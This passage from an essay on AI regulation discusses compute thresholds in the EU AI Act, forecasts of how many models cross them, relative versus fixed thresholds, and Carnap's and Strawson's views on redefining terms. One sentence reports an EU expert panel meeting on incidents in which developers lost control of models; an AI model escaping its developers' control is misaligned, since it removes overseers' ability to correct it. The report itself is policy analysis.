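The median count is 23 models above a threshold of 10^25 at the end of 2024, 24 above 10^26 at the end of 2026, and 27 above 10^27 at the end of 2028. A legislator who wanted about 25 models above the threshold would therefore have to multiply it by ten every two years. Raising the European threshold once, to 10^26, would have returned the count at the end of 2026 to about its level two years earlier, but the count would have more than tripled by the end of 2028.

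Kumar and Manning tested the method by running it for 2020 to 2023, and every count they observed fell inside its 90% range. That is weak evidence, because they had fitted the method to data from 2017 to 2023, which included the years they tested, and some of the ranges were very wide. Their median estimate of 23 models above 10^25 at the end of 2024 is a somewhat better check, since another count found 24, but they had set the size of that year's largest run from the data.

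The EU could regulate more models than forecast, because the database leaves out models that aren't notable and companies that modify models can also have duties. It could also regulate fewer, since some developers won't offer their models in Europe and some image generators may not count as general-purpose.

Even so, the growth could strain regulators. The median forecast implies 48 new models above 10^25 FLOP in 2028, almost one a week. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times report that the AI Office's safety unit had only about 40 people. They have to examine safety reports and incidents as well as decide which models belong in the class. Kumar and Manning suggest that governments could hire more staff and relax the requirements for less risky models, or exempt some models entirely.

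### Thresholds that follow the largest run

A *relative threshold* moves with the largest training run. Kumar and Manning describe a rule in which a regulator identifies the largest model every three months. For the next three months, duties apply to any new model trained with at least a tenth as much compute. They forecast a median of 14 to 16 such models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90% range of 6 to 35. If the cutoff were about a third instead of a tenth, the median would be 6 to 8.

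These figures are stable partly because of the method. Kumar and Manning divide each year's compute according to size relative to the largest run, and make the same assumptions about that run's share for every year from 2025, so the number of models near the top changes little. In the database, the number of models within a factor of ten of the largest run was 7 in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023. There was no steady trend, but a regulator planning for 15 models could have had as few as 7 or as many as 19.

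A relative threshold also makes a company's duties depend on what its rivals do. Suppose the largest run so far took 5 × 10^26 operations, which puts the threshold at 5 × 10^25. If a company then uses 3 × 10^27 operations to train a model, the threshold rises to 3 × 10^26 at the next update. A developer planning a run of 2 × 10^26 operations loses its duties, though nothing about its own model has changed. Training can also take longer than three months, so a developer might begin under one threshold and finish under another unless the rule fixed its status at the start.

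Setting the threshold also requires knowing the size of the largest run. Kumar and Manning took OpenAI's GPT-4o, at 3.8 × 10^25 operations, as the largest model of 2024, but that figure is an estimate, because OpenAI has not published one. If the true figure were twice as high, the threshold would also double. A regulator could rely on confidential reports from companies, but outsiders then couldn't check how the threshold was set, which would remove one of the main attractions of counting compute.

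The result for Llama 3.1 405B is uncertain. If the largest training runs reached between 2.5 × 10^26 and 2.5 × 10^27 operations by mid-2026, as fivefold yearly growth implies, a threshold set at a tenth of that would lie between 2.5 × 10^25 and 2.5 × 10^26. The model would exceed the threshold only if the threshold were near the bottom of that range.

Whether this is the right result depends on where the risk comes from, as it does for capability tests that change as the best models improve. Kumar and Manning note that a relative threshold makes sense if the risk comes from being ahead of other models, and a fixed one if it comes from the absolute amount of compute.

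### Whether Europe has changed its threshold

The European Commission has considered changing the 10^25 compute threshold for more than a year. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that the Commission would brief member states on its plans in September 2025. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission preferred to keep the question separate from its wider effort to simplify digital rules, and the resulting regulation left Article 51, which sets the threshold, unchanged.

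A revision of the compute threshold looked more likely in February 2026. An internal Commission note seen by the news service MLex listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. According to press reports summarised in Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026), a delegated act tentatively scheduled for 2026 might change the number. The Commission gave lower priority to clarifying the qualitative criteria that supplement compute, so providers could expect a new threshold sooner than clearer guidance on when a model below it would count.

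*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to an update by April, although experts and governments had urged one and tens of models were about to pass 10^25. It presented the decision as a choice between keeping up with the technology and keeping the law predictable. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers in August, and Article 51 still contained the original figure in September. Parliament and the Council have at least three months to object to a delegated act unless both agree to waive the period, so one notified in December 2026 would normally not apply before March 2027.

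Meta has until 2 August 2027 to bring Llama 3.1 405B into compliance. If the threshold rose to 10^26 before then, the presumption would stop applying to the model before Meta had to meet any of the duties. The Commission could still designate the model based on its capabilities or impact, but that would be hard to justify for a model so far behind the current leaders.

The European Commission has appointed 60 independent experts to a scientific panel that advises it on matters including the classification of general-purpose models. Bengio is a member, and so are Marius Hobbhahn and Lorenzo Pacchiardi, who helped write the Joint Research Centre's proposals for testing capability. In October 2026 the panel held a special meeting to discuss incidents in which developers lost control of models. It also discussed technical developments in how well people can monitor models and in recursive self-improvement,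 in which AI helps to build its successors.

A legal update on Mondaq dates the Commission's guidelines to 18 July 2026, which would mean that the Commission had reissued them, but this is almost certainly a mistake. The Commission's page for the *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives 18 July 2025, and the Swedish version of the page still presented the 2025 guidelines in late August 2026. The guidelines' lower figure of 10^23 for general-purpose models therefore still stands, as does the rule that a company becomes a provider if its modification uses more than a third of the original compute.

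An individual model can sometimes leave the class without a change to the threshold. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* lists requests for reassessment among the documents that providers can submit. Providers can make these requests for models that the Commission itself designated, and must give new reasons that have arisen since the decision. Reassessment suits a model that has fallen behind, but it doesn't change the threshold for other models.

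### Correcting a definition or changing the subject

When a regulator changes a numerical threshold, it may be correcting a mistake about which models belong in the category, or it may be applying the old name to a new category. Carnap's account of explication, which Vermeulen recommended for disputes over words like "terrorism", helps distinguish the two.

In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), Carnap described explication as replacing an inexact concept with a more exact one. The new concept should be similar enough to the old one to replace it in most uses, have exact rules, be fruitful, meaning that it helps people state general laws, and be as simple as these other aims allow. For example, zoologists replaced the everyday concept of "fish" as an animal that lives in water with a narrower one that excludes whales, because the remaining animals have far more in common. Carnap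 held that an explication can be more or less satisfactory but not strictly right or wrong, because the old concept was too vague to settle the matter.

In a 1963 volume on Carnap's work, the Oxford philosopher P.F. Strawson objected that replacing an ordinary concept with a tidier one changes the subject instead of solving the philosophical problem, because someone puzzled by the ordinary concept wants to understand that concept. He compared it to giving a physiology textbook to a person who says, with a sigh, that they wish they understood the human heart. In the same volume, Carnap compared ordinary language to a pocketknife, useful for a hundred things, and said that some jobs need a more specialised tool.

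Strawson's objection, that redefining a term changes the subject, has less force against a legislator than against a philosopher, because a statute is supposed to give people a rule they can follow. But it still has a legal version. If legislators vote to impose duties on one group of models and a later definition covers a quite different group, the duties fall on companies that nobody had in mind. The philosopher Herman Cappelen argues in *Fixing Language* (2018) that people can keep discussing the same topic while the set of things a word applies to changes. If so, a few models moving in or out of a category isn't enough to show that a regulator has changed the subject. The test is whether the new definition still serves the aim that justified the old one.

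The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries whose recommendations many governments copy, revised its definition of an AI system in November 2023. The 2019 definition described a machine-based system that can, "for a given set of human-defined objectives", make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. The new one describes a system that has "explicit or implicit objectives" and infers from its input how to generate outputs "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". It also adds that some systems adapt after people start using them.

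| System | 2019 wording | 2023 wording |
|---|---|---|
| Spam filter trained on examples | In | In |
| Program that writes a poem on request | Doubtful | In |
| Thermostat with a fixed rule | Arguably in | Probably out |

The revised definition covers some systems that the 2019 one left out and excludes others that it covered. It corrects the earlier definition without changing the subject, because the new wording is closer to what people already meant by "AI". OpenAI had released GPT-2, a text generator, in February 2019, and nobody doubted that it was AI. A poem isn't obviously a prediction, a recommendation or a decision, so leaving out "content" was a mistake by the OECD's own standards. A thermostat fit the 2019 wording, since it decides when to turn on the heating for an objective that people have set, but hardly anyone would call it AI. By Carnap's standard, the revision is more similar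 to the old concept, though not clearly more exact, because "infers" is itself vague.

The OECD wanted governments to be able to refer to the same systems. It wasn't trying to determine whether a machine is really intelligent, and neither text answers that question. Strawson might reply that the OECD had therefore changed the subject in 2019.

The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, takes its definition of AI from a 2020 statute that closely follows the OECD's 2019 text, whereas the EU and California use versions of the 2023 text. A defence lawyer could argue that a program that writes essays is not AI under the bill because it makes no "predictions, recommendations or decisions". A court would probably reject this, since a language model works by predicting the next piece of text. The dispute would be verbal, because the two sides could agree about everything the program does, but the developer's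 duties would still depend on its outcome.

The same test applies to compute thresholds, and it depends on whether a law states an aim separately from its number. The EU's systemic-risk class consists of models whose capabilities match the most advanced, and training compute above 10^25 operations is evidence of that. Raising the number to 10^26 would correct the evidence if most models between the two figures no longer came close to the most advanced. California defines a frontier model by a compute threshold and a requirement that the model be general, but the legislature's instruction to keep the definition at the frontier of development supplies an aim. The FRONTIER Act's stated aim is to cover models that present catastrophic risk. An official who could only raise its threshold could correct it for covering too many models but not too few.

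People can also support the same new number for different reasons. A scientist might want the EU to raise its threshold because a model trained with 10^25 operations is no longer among the most advanced, which tests could confirm or refute. France and Germany wanted to raise it to ease the burden on their companies. If a French model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations turned out to match the best in the world, the scientist would have to put it back in the class, but the French government would still have its reason to exclude it.
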